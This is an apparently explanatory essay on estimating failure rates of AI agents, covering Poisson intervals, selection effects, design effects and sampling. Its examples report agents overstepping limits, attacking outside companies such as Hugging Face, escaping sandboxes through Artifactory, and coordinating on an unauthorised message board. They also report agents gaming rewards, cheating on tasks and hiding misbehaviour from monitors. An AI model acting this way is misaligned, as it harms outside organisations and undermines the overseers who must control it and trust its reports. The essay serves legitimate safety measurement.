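All three shares are correct, but they measure different things. The 90% covers agents that had already settled on the board when the attack began. The 58% also covers agents that stopped before it began, so it partly measures how long agents ran. The share of all agents launched is the closest to a failure rate for the test, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate it exactly, because OpenAI redacted the number launched from the report by Wijk and colleagues.

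No row of the table gives a failure rate for deployed agents, because the test included no runs from everyday use.

Press coverage sometimes omitted the denominator, the total number of agents tested. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* described "roughly 700 OpenAI agents taking part" in the test, but that was the number that attacked. The Indian Express's *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reported that OpenAI had run the test across "hundreds of agent instances". A reader of both articles could reasonably conclude that nearly every agent tested had attacked Hugging Face, when the true share was at most a few per cent.

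### Larger counts and looser definitions

Even a large number of incidents gives no failure rate if we don't know how often the systems were used or tested. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* pointed out that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small failure rate could produce that many incidents. "Or more" is too vague to give a rate, because 20,000 incidents would be 10% of 200,000 tests but 0.1% of 20 million.

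The count also depends on what counts as an incident. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, the total includes successful and failed attempts, some of them from tests in which companies were trying to make models misbehave. A failed attempt in such a test may be useful evidence about a model, but it is very different from a break-in at another company.

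Two of OpenAI's later disclosures show how hard it can be to decide what counts as a failure. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. What the agent that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September did sounds much less sinister, but Tom's Hardware reported that an automatic "kill switch" failed to stop its training run, which continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it manually.

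A database of harmful intentions might include the email scripts and leave out the chatbot. A database of control failures might do the opposite, especially if it used a United Nations scientific panel's definition of loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Either definition is reasonable, but an analyst has to apply the same one to every run in the denominator. If she counts unexecuted scripts as incidents, she must also search for them in the runs that seemed harmless.

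### One event in a million runs

Suppose somebody settles the definition and finds one incident in a million runs. The estimated rate is one in a million, but the true rate could easily be much higher or lower.

Let λ (the Greek letter lambda) be the expected number of incidents, which is the average we would get if we could repeat the same million runs many times. If incidents are rare and independent of one another, the number in any one repetition follows the Poisson distribution:

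Probability of no incidents = e^−λ

Probability of exactly one incident = λe^−λ

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A 95% interval for λ leaves out values so low that even one incident would be surprising, and values so high that it would be surprising to see only one. "Surprising" means having a probability below 2.5%:

Lower limit: 1 − e^−λ = 0.025, so λ = about 0.025

Upper limit: e^−λ × (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ = about 5.6

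The upper limit is about 220 times the lower one. If the one incident occurred in a million runs, the rate could be between 1 in 40 million and 1 in 180,000. Over 100 million similar runs a year with the same agents, people should expect as few as two or three incidents or more than 550. A company might reasonably accept the lower figure but shut down the service over the higher one.

The interval is wide because there was only one incident. With 10 incidents, it would run from 4.8 to 18.4, with the upper end about 4 times the lower. With 100, it would run from 81 to 122, a ratio of 1.5. Counting each of the 700 attacking agents as a separate incident to narrow the interval would be a mistake, because the calculation assumes that incidents are independent and these agents were working together.

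### When the event is the reason for looking

The Poisson interval also assumes that the analyst would have examined the million runs even if they contained no incident. People who write retrospectives usually start from an incident and would not have looked at those runs if nothing had gone wrong.

One incident gives no failure rate for the same reason that interviews with lottery winners don't give the odds of winning. Everyone interviewed has won, whether the chance was one in a thousand or one in a billion. To learn the odds, the interviewer would have to find out how many people bought tickets.

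To allow for this, an analyst should ask how probable it was that she would find exactly one incident, given that there was at least one. The calculation takes three steps:

1. The probability of exactly one incident is λe^−λ.
2. The probability of at least one is 1 − e^−λ.
3. Dividing the probability of exactly one by the probability of at least one gives λe^−λ / (1 − e^−λ), and multiplying the top and bottom by e^λ simplifies this to λ / (e^λ − 1).

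The table compares the result with the ordinary probability of exactly one incident.

| Expected incidents (λ) | Probability of exactly one | Probability of exactly one, given at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 99.95% |
| 0.1 | 9.0% | 95.1% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 58.2% |
| 3 | 14.9% | 15.7% |
| 5.6 | 2.1% | 2.1% |

For an analyst who would have looked anyway, one incident fits best with an expected number of incidents, λ, of 1. For an analyst who looked only because of the incident, the fit keeps improving as λ falls towards zero. Under a Poisson model, the probability of exactly one incident, given at least one, is λ/(e^λ − 1). When λ is tiny, e^λ is almost exactly 1 + λ, so this probability is close to 1. The second analyst can therefore conclude that the rate is above zero, but can't rule out a rate as low as one in a billion.

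The upper limit falls only slightly, from 5.6 to about 5.4, because a high rate would probably have produced more than one incident. Even this upper limit holds only if we would have heard about the other incidents, and many never become public.

The correction does not apply to everyone. Some forecasters on Metaculus had been asking since 2024 whether an AI would break into systems on its own, and they would have counted a year without a case as evidence too. They can use the ordinary Poisson calculation, but it requires the number of runs of every AI agent over the whole period, which nobody has published. Anthropic's review of its own tests in July is a better case because it covered a stated number of runs and was prompted by OpenAI's announcement, before Anthropic knew of any incident of its own.

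### A rate calculated from one disaster

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, made this mistake while illustrating a method for estimating the risks of automation. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released software with a configuration error and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah define the expected loss from a deployment as the probability of a failure, times the probability that a failure causes harm, times the average size of the harm. They then used the actual loss as the expected loss, with 0.9 as the probability of harm and $500 million as the most the firm could have lost:

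$440 million ≈ probability of failure × 0.9 × $500 million

Srivastava and Sah calculated a failure probability of about 0.98 per deployment by treating Knight Capital's $440 million loss as an expected loss. But an expected loss is an average over all deployments, including those that went well, and $440 million is the loss from one that went badly. Applied to a jackpot winner, the same method would imply that nearly every lottery ticket wins. Later in the paper, Srivastava and Sah correctly include the total number of deployments among the data needed to turn counts of harm into rates, but they did not have that number for Knight Capital.

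The error weakens Srivastava and Sah's argument that better human oversight, at $1 million to $5 million a year, would have easily paid for itself. In their example, oversight cuts the probability that a failure causes harm from 0.9 to 0.15. If 98% of deployments fail, this saves about $368 million per deployment on average. If one in 1,000 fails, it saves $375,000. A firm that deploys new software ten times a year would then save $3.75 million a year. It might still think the oversight worth buying, but the decision would be much closer.

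### Agents that influence one another

Studying the agents one by one does not avoid the problem of a single event, even though 1,200 agents on a message board sounds like a large sample. The 90% figure for the group of 533 would be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points only if each agent had decided independently whether to attack.

Wijk and colleagues found that participation in the attack rose quickly from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. An analyst who measured participation before the discovery would have got a much lower figure than one who measured it afterwards, and both figures would have had small, misleading margins of error.

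Agents also gave one another work. The investigators traced the history of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received assignments that came from a single coordinating agent, sometimes through intermediaries. Failures came in clusters too. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes, after several agents had tried the same risky experiment on themselves. No other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four stops. The investigators did not confirm that the experiment was the cause, but another agent warned the rest to stop running it.

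Statisticians allow for this kind of dependence with a design effect, which measures how much less a sample tells us because its members resemble one another. For a group of m agents, the formula is:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation within the group. It is 0 if knowing what one agent did tells us nothing about the others, and 1 if they all do the same thing. Nobody has measured it for the message board, but if it was 0.5:

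1 + (1,200 − 1) × 0.5 = 600.5

1,200 / 600.5 = about 2

The 1,200 agents would then give about as much information as 2 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 10, and with a correlation of 0.01, to about 92. Adding more agents to the same board would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation ρ, so even a million agents with a correlation of 0.5 would be equivalent to about 2.

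An analyst also cannot estimate the correlation from this one board. She would need several boards that had no contact with one another. The correlation would be close to 1 if nearly every agent attacked on some boards and hardly any did on others, and close to 0 if about 58% attacked on every board.

Agents can also behave alike without communicating, because copies of a model share what they learned in training. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI found it had inadvertently trained the models involved to cheat and to communicate with each other. A thousand separate runs of one model can give a good estimate of how that model behaves, but they are much weaker evidence about models with different training.

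Even a careful count can be hard to interpret if the failures are not independent. Four of the six runs that Anthropic found among its 141,006 affected the same organisation. Counting every run gives a rate of 4.3 per 100,000, while counting those four as one incident gives 2.1. The lower figure is probably safer for calculating an uncertainty interval, because whatever led one run into that organisation's systems may well have led the other three there too.

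### How far one event should change people's minds

A statistician could fairly object that this is too pessimistic. When the exposure is known, one event gives some information about the failure rate, and it can bring people's differing estimates of that rate much closer together.

Suppose that a pessimist expects agents to fail in 1 run in 1,000, and an optimist expects 1 in 1,000,000. Each describes their uncertainty with a Gamma distribution, a common choice for unknown rates because it is easy to update. Each also holds their view as firmly as if it came from a single past failure, so the pessimist reasons as though she had seen 1 failure in 1,000 runs, and the optimist as though he had seen 1 in 1,000,000. They then learn of one failure in 100,000 new runs. To update, they add the new failures to the old failures and the new runs to the old runs:

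Pessimist: (1 + 1) / (1,000 + 100,000) = about 2 in 100,000

Optimist: (1 + 1) / (1,000,000 + 100,000) = about 2 in 1,000,000

The estimates first differed by a factor of a thousand and now differ by a factor of only eleven, so we can learn something about a rate from a single case.

However, the estimates moved closer together because of the 100,000 runs, not because of the failure. If none of those runs had failed, the estimates would be about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,100,000, which are also elevenfold apart. The failure doubled both estimates, so the ratio between them stayed the same. The pessimist lowered her estimate a lot because she had expected about 100 failures and saw one.

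We therefore can't calculate the failure rate without knowing how many runs there were. The next table shows what the same two people should conclude from one failure in different numbers of runs.

| Runs in which the one failure occurred | Pessimist's new estimate | Optimist's new estimate | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | About 500-fold |
| 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | About 11-fold |
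| 100 million | 2 in 100 million | 2 in 100 million | About 1% |

If a news report doesn't state the exposure, neither of them knows which row applies. They could guess, but they would probably disagree about the guess.

The result also depends on how firmly they held their original views. If each had treated their view as based on ten past failures instead of one, the gap would still be about 92-fold after 100,000 runs.

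The estimates also depend on how they came to hear of the failure. If they looked at the 100,000 runs only because one had failed, they should use the formula for the probability of exactly one failure given at least one. The pessimist's estimate then falls to about 1.4 in 100,000. The optimist's falls slightly, from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 0.95 in 1,000,000, because he already knew that the runs included a failure and has learnt only that there was no second one. However alarming the incident was, it gives him no reason to raise his estimate.

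### "AI agents" is not one population

Even when the exposure is known, the analyst has to decide which runs to group together. A teenager driving in the rain belongs to several groups, such as drivers, teenage drivers and drivers on wet roads, and each has a different accident rate. Choosing which group's rate to apply to a particular case is called the reference class problem.

AI agents differ so much that an average failure rate can be badly wrong for any one of them. According to Business Today's *AI safety alarms grow*, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of test runs, while a Mythos model from the same company reportedly tried in 25%. If the tests were comparable, one model was about 17 times as likely to try as the other, and their average of about 13% describes neither. Neither model's figure is a rate for everyday use. According to Free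 Press Journal, Anthropic explained that these were adversarial tests in which the model could not complete its task any other way.

The agents in the July attack were unusual in several ways. Most ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI called highly persistent, many had impossible tasks, some had computing budgets large enough to run for days, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its usual hacking filters. Each of these could plausibly have made an attack more likely, so leaving any of them out of the reference class's definition could change the failure rate.

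The right class also depends on who needs the rate.

| Reference class | Who might need the rate | What the Hugging Face incident contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The same model on the same test with the same settings | OpenAI, when deciding whether to repeat the test | Several batches of agents, which influenced one another through a shared message board |
| Any company's agents in hacking tests | Companies whose systems such agents could reach | One incident, to be combined with others that had different causes |
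| Agents in everyday use with normal safeguards | Businesses and private users | No runs at all |

Combining incidents from several companies gives a larger count, but it can mix failures that need different remedies. Tom's Guide noted that OpenAI's agents had worked around restrictions, whereas Google, Meta and Anthropic blamed test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet. In Meta's case, an outside testing firm had made the mistake, and the model then exploited a weakness in another company's service and changed its internal systems. Better network settings might have prevented that incident, but they might have done less to stop agents that were looking for a way out.

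The choice of class can also make a disagreement look bigger than it is. Some OpenAI staff reportedly regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off. They may be right if the class is "hundreds of agents attack an outside company together", since no other case is known. But the incident was one of many if the class is "agents set up a message board without permission". Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to do this since at least May, and people have reported similar boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

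There is no formula for choosing which class of cases to count. A narrower class contains cases that are more alike, but fewer of them. If an analyst defines the class by every detail of the July test, she is left with one case and a failure rate of 100%. The rate will be tiny if she counts every run in which an agent summarised a document or booked a meeting, and OpenAI would be unwise to rely on it when planning another hacking test. The best she can do is define the class by features that probably affect the outcome and fit the decision somebody has to make. She should do this before calculating the rate, because afterwards she could easily find a class that gives the answer she wanted.

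## How a failure rate for deployed agents would be measured

A company that wants to know how often its deployed agents fail has to examine ordinary runs, including those that nobody complained about. It must define what counts as a failure, choose a unit of use, draw a random sample from its records, measure how often its detection method is wrong, and publish the result with an uncertainty interval. Factories have long checked their products in a similar way. This is harder with AI agents because the failures people worry about most are rare and the records contain customers' private information.

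### Defining a failure and a unit of use

In October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It offers a usable definition of a "control incident" as significant actions that an AI agent takes without being instructed to and that breach limits its operator stated or implied. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

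Two people could still read the same transcript and disagree about whether an action was "significant" or what the operator had implied. In the tests where Anthropic's models broke into real companies, the prompt told Claude it had no internet access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden data. One model attacked a real company in four runs, and in two of them it wrongly concluded that the testers had included the company on purpose. NDTV Profit's *Claude AI Models Breached Three Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) describes another model that scanned about 9,000 possible targets, broke into one company's application, realised the company was real and stopped. A company measuring a failure rate needs written rules for judging such cases. It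 should also have two people judge some of the same transcripts separately, to see how much the rate depends on the reader.

The agencies leave out actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. This suits researchers who want to know whether agents overstep their limits on their own. But a business whose files an agent has deleted may not care whether an attacker misled the agent. Parnes (2026) complained in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims exposed. A company could count both kinds of action and report them separately.

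The measurement should also count failures separately from harms, as Srivastava and Sah do in their formula for expected loss. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, so a count of harms might omit the episode even though the model failed. Counting failures measures the agent better, because harm also depends on whether other people or systems catch the mistake.

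Measuring failures per hour instead of per run can reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose one agent answers short requests and fails once in 10,000 runs of six minutes each, while another works on long projects and fails once in 1,000 runs of ten hours each. The short-request agent fails a tenth as often per run but ten times as often per hour, because its 10,000 runs took 1,000 hours in total and the other agent's 1,000 runs took 10,000 hours. Runs are easier to sample, since each has its own transcript, but a company whose agents do very different work should publish both rates.

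### How many runs to examine

Finding no failures in a sample doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = about −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p = about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The limit is one-sided. An interval that allowed 2.5% at each end would give about 3.7/n.)

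| Rate the company wants to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

One failure in n runs raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A company that examined 30,000 runs and found one failure could claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,300. With no failures, it could have claimed 1 in 10,000, and to reach that limit now it would need roughly 47,000 runs in total with no second failure. It would need more if the runs influenced one another or shared a faulty setting, so it should spread the sample over many customers and days.

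A company can sensibly concentrate on its riskiest runs if it takes into account how many other runs there are. Suppose agents had administrator credentials in 10,000 runs and lacked them in another 990,000. The company examines 5,000 random runs from each group and finds ten failures in the group with credentials and none in the other. It should expect about 20 failures among all 10,000 runs with credentials. By the rule of three, however, the failure rate in the larger group could be as high as 0.06%. That would be about 594 failures, so most of the failures could be in the group where the company found none.

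A random sample also requires a complete list of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's July search of its test runs missed a set of transcripts, which it noticed in August while assembling material for METR. These included a fourth break-in, from January 2026. A random sample of the runs covered by the July search could not have included it.

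### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

At ten minutes per transcript, 30,000 transcripts would take one person 5,000 hours to read. Companies therefore use software, often another AI model, to flag suspicious runs, and they have to allow for its errors. Let s be the share of true failures that the detector catches and f the share of other runs that it wrongly flags:

Share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

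Solving for the true rate gives:

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a detector flags 0.5% of runs, catches 80% of true failures and wrongly flags 0.3% of the rest:

(0.005 − 0.003) / (0.8 − 0.003) = about 0.25%

In 100,000 runs, this detector would raise 500 flags, of which about 200 would be real failures and 300 would be false alarms. It would miss another 50 failures. The true failure rate is therefore about 0.25%, half the 0.5% of runs flagged.

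The answer depends heavily on the false flags.

| Share of harmless runs wrongly flagged | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.38% |
| 0.3% | 0.25% |
| 0.4% | 0.13% |
| 0.5% | 0% |

If the detector flags 0.5% of harmless runs, the 500 flags are no evidence of any failures. Errors in s, the share of true failures the detector catches, matter less here. The corrected rate would be 0.34% if the detector caught only 60% of true failures and 0.21% if it caught 95%.

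A company would have to check about 46,000 harmless runs by hand to measure a false-flag rate of 0.3% to within 0.05 percentage points. Checking the 500 flags by hand takes far less work. If the checkers confirm 200, the company can divide by 0.8 to allow for missed failures, which gives 250 failures in 100,000 runs, or 0.25% again. This method doesn't require the false-flag rate, as long as the checkers are right.

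The company still has to find out how many failures the detector misses, which is difficult when failures are rare. In the example, the 50 missed failures are spread over 99,500 unflagged runs, or about 1 in 2,000. If the company checked 1,000 of these runs at random, it would have a 60% chance of finding no failures and could then trust the detector too much.

An alternative is to check whether the detector finds known failures. After discovering its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is encouraging, but a method that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four also came from tests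 built by the same outside partner, so the search may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of failure.

The published interval should include uncertainty about the detector as well as uncertainty from sampling. With hundreds of millions of runs, sampling uncertainty almost disappears, so an interval that covered only that would make the measurement look far more precise than it was.

### When the reviewed runs are not a random sample

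Companies often read only the transcripts that set off an alarm or led to a complaint. Suppose that there were 1,000 runs, that staff reviewed 100 of them without choosing at random, and that 8 of the 100 had failed. The other 900 may contain no failures, or they may all be failures:

Lowest possible share: 8 / 1,000 = 0.8%

Highest possible share: (8 + 900) / 1,000 = 90.8%

Suppose staff review 500 of 1,000 runs, not chosen at random, and find 40 failures. The true failure rate could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the unreviewed runs failed, to 54%, if all of them did. If staff instead drew just 100 runs at random and found 8 failures, the 95% interval would run from about 4% to 15%, so reading more transcripts is a poor substitute for drawing them at random. The economist Charles Manski worked out how to calculate bounds like the 4% and 54% here, and Srivastava and Sah suggest using his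 methods on incident databases.

It is implausible that all 900 unreviewed runs failed, but ruling it out requires an assumption. If the alarms tend to flag the worst runs, the unreviewed runs should fail no more often than the reviewed ones, so the highest possible share of failed runs falls from 90.8% to 8%. An analyst who relies on this assumption should state it, because readers may know of failures that don't set off alarms.

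The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes an example from July 2026 in its *Incident Report* (2026). Its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent responsible had been trying to put malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the same test and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of them, compared with the one it would have found by reviewing only the run that raised the alarm.

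### What the best available figures measure

The AISI figure is unusually good in one respect, because both the number of failures and the number of runs are known. AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading and listed 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 10 runs break down as follows. The intervals assume that the runs were independent.

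| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall rate of 8.2% depends partly on how many runs AISI gave each model. It would probably have been much higher if every run had used Mythos 5. The 44 clean runs from the other five models are too few to show that those models are safe, especially since the runs were divided among them.

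The runs were not fully independent either. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions as part of a single sustained plan. An agent also left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Intervals that accounted for this dependence would be wider than those in the table.

AISI had also made misbehaviour easier by leaving internet access open, switching off the developers' filters against hacking, and not telling the agents to avoid deceiving people. A mistake in some prompts led agents to believe they could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope, although agents with correct instructions sometimes misbehaved too. AISI wrote that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* similarly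 warned against treating 10 in 122 as a failure rate for commercial AI.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is closer to everyday use, because it covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR documented 44 incidents in which, according to The Decoder, agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. But METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the incidents came from public documents, private reports by companies and cheating on METR's own tasks. They were collected rather than sampled, and there is no total to divide them by, so they don't give a failure rate. They are more useful for learning what misbehaviour looks like, and METR rated them by how far the agents exceeded their limits and how hard they tried to hide it.

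According to an AI-written summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, agents cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. Even if the summary is accurate, the share of all runs that involved cheating could be quite different. Suppose that 25 of 100 runs succeed and 4 of those involve cheating. Those 4 are 16% of the successes but only 4% of all runs, and any failed runs that involved cheating would add to the 4%.

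Anthropic's searches are much larger, but the rate they imply depends on which transcripts count as exposure.

| Exposure | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 test runs in the July search | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 481 million transcripts in the wider search | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The bottom row makes the agents look safest but is probably the least informative. Most of the 481 million transcripts had no sign of internet access, which an agent would need to break into another company online. The July figure is the most relevant to agents that could have done so, although the July search missed some transcripts. The wider search covered tests, training environments and the logs of agents working for other agents. None of the three figures is a failure rate for customers using Claude.

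### What reporting rules would supply

More complete reporting would improve the count of incidents, but it would not by itself produce a rate. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, which mainly concern organisations that train or test advanced agents but may also apply to those that deploy them. The practices include notifying anyone affected, meeting legal reporting duties, and then voluntarily sharing details of incidents and near misses with the government. The summary lists no request for exposure data, such as the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

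The practices on evidence have a similar limitation. Under these, companies should preserve environments, network logs and the actions that safeguards blocked, but only as far as investigating an incident requires. A company could follow this advice and still delete its uneventful runs, which an auditor would need for a random sample. Keeping the full records of a random 1% of runs would provide that sample and take far less storage than keeping everything.

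The US government is still working out its system for reporting AI incidents. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for further work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants had asked for common reporting formats. A common form could easily include a line for the number of comparable runs in the reporting period.

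Proposals from outside government also concentrate on explaining individual incidents. Eurasia Review suggests a short record of each serious event or near miss, covering the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond the assignment, the evidence, the effects on others and how people contained it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs and details of the agent's tools for investigators, because voluntary public databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. Both proposals would help investigators find causes, but calculating a rate would also require a count of other runs with the same kind of assignment and tools.

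The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and California and New York have passed laws with reporting duties for developers of the most advanced models. Laws like these may not require companies to report how much their systems are used, and without that information a change in the number of incidents doesn't show whether the failure rate has changed.

The measured failure rate also depends on the threshold for reporting. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires a serious result, such as a death or major disruption to critical infrastructure. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from its July test, so a similar event would probably fall outside the definition, however worrying the agents' behaviour. Ezell and colleagues point out that aviation and healthcare also collect data on near misses. These are more common than accidents, so a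 change in their rate is easier to detect.

### Privacy, cost and commercial secrecy

Random sampling means reading the records of customers who did nothing wrong, and those records may include medical histories, legal advice or unreleased software. Keeping more logs can also conflict with a company's duty to hold as little personal data as possible. National Law Review advises companies to resolve this conflict before an incident.

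Software can do some of the measuring without storing the records. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system for business customers that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. A similar system could count suspected failures as they happened and keep only the totals. But nobody could later check whether the suspected failures were real or search for missed cases, so the detector's error rates would have to come from elsewhere, such as test runs with planted failures.

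Asking customers to volunteer their records is fairer to them but brings back the problem of non-random review. Suppose volunteers account for 60% of runs and 0.1% of their runs fail. The overall rate could be anywhere from 0.06% to about 40%, unless the company can show that volunteers use agents much as other customers do. Volunteers may well differ, since a hospital or a law firm has more reason to refuse than a company that uses agents to write advertisements.

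Cost is a weaker objection for large companies than for small ones. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of computing credits on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that price, examining 30,000 runs would cost around $9 million, but ordinary runs should cost far less because those transcripts were unusually long. Eurasia Review raises the concern that only the largest laboratories could meet a demanding standard, and proposes common templates and shared testing facilities. A small company could also set an easier target, such as ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which takes only 3,000 runs without a failure.

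Companies may also want to hide how much their customers use their agents, or how many agents they run in tests, as OpenAI did when it redacted the number launched in July. A random sample largely avoids this problem, because "three failures in 30,000 randomly chosen runs" is enough to calculate a rate and an interval, whether the company had a million runs that month or a billion. An outside auditor would need to see the complete list of runs to confirm that the sample was random and that nothing was missing, but wouldn't have to publish the total.

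A company might fear that honest measurement will make it look worse than its competitors. A company that catches 90% of its failures will report three times as many as an equally reliable rival that catches 30%. If both had to publish their detectors' error rates, readers could correct for the difference in detection.

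## What one incident can establish, and for which systems

Until companies measure failure rates in this way, people who buy, insure or regulate AI agents will have to reason from a few well-documented incidents. One incident can prove that a type of failure is possible, which refutes any claim that it never happens. It can also show how the failure happened and identify a safeguard that did not work. Whether those lessons apply to another system depends on how closely that system and its surroundings resemble those in the incident.

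### What a single case can prove

A single incident is enough to prove that something can happen. The Hugging Face incident proved that AI agents can find one another after their developer has tried to isolate them, and that they can attack an outside company without a human directing the attack.

One case can also refute a claim that something never happens, provided the claim covers the conditions of that case. The July attack refutes the claim that AI agents never attack outsiders unless somebody tells them to. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that AI agents with their normal safeguards on never attack outsiders, because OpenAI had switched some of the safeguards off, though that claim may also be false. Anyone who made the broad claim in June was wrong, even if they switched to the narrower one in August.

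A claim that something is very rare is harder to refute. If each agent has a one-in-a-million chance of starting such an attack, the chance that at least one of 20,000 independent agents does so is about 2%. The incident is a good reason to doubt the one-in-a-million figure, but doesn't rule it out.

A single case can also show that a mechanism operated, if the records cover each step. OpenAI searched its training records and found tasks on which it had rewarded agents for breaking limits. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to write files into the environment that held the original, copied the answer and received a reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, which had no setting for this. It found that its browser had unlimited privileges on the machine and used them to change the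 time. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal research model.

These records establish that OpenAI's training rewarded rule-breaking before July, but not that the attack would have been impossible without those rewards. To find that out, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without the rewards and give it the same test.

A single failure shows that a safeguard is not sufficient, but the safeguard may still be useful. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent that tried to reach the internet directly. The agent then got out through Artifactory, the software store. Removing the controls in response would have been a mistake, because they had blocked the direct route.

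### The dispute over single cases

Social scientists have argued for decades about how much one case can prove beyond this. In *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba argued that researchers who study a few cases should follow the same logic as statisticians. They doubted that a single observation could test a theory, because most outcomes have several causes, measurements contain errors and chance affects the result. They advised finding more observations, either in other cases or within the same one. Timothy McKeown objected in his review of the book, *Case Studies and the Statistical Worldview* (2003), that this approach could not explain why researchers sometimes attach importance to a single case.

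Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, argued that researchers can sometimes generalise from one case, depending on which case it is and how they chose it. His main example is Galileo's argument against Aristotle, who held that heavier objects fall faster. If that were true, two equal weights would fall faster joined together than apart, which seemed absurd to Galileo. The invention of the air pump later let people watch a piece of lead and a feather fall at the same speed in a vacuum. Lead and feathers are so different that a rule covering both probably covers everything in between, so nobody needed a large random sample of falling objects.

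The example supports relying on a single case less strongly for AI agents than for physics. A feather in a vacuum falls the same way every time, so one trial is nearly as informative as a thousand. An agent may do different things when given the same task twice, so King, Keohane and Verba's point about chance applies in full.

The two sides also disagree less than their tone suggests. Flyvbjerg defends using a case to test a specific proposition, but he accepts that large random samples have value and thinks the choice of method should depend on the problem. John Gerring, in *What Is a Case Study?* (2004), likewise describes trade-offs between studying one case and comparing many. One well-chosen AI incident can disprove a claim that something never happens, but estimating how often it happens requires the larger number of cases that King, Keohane and Verba wanted.

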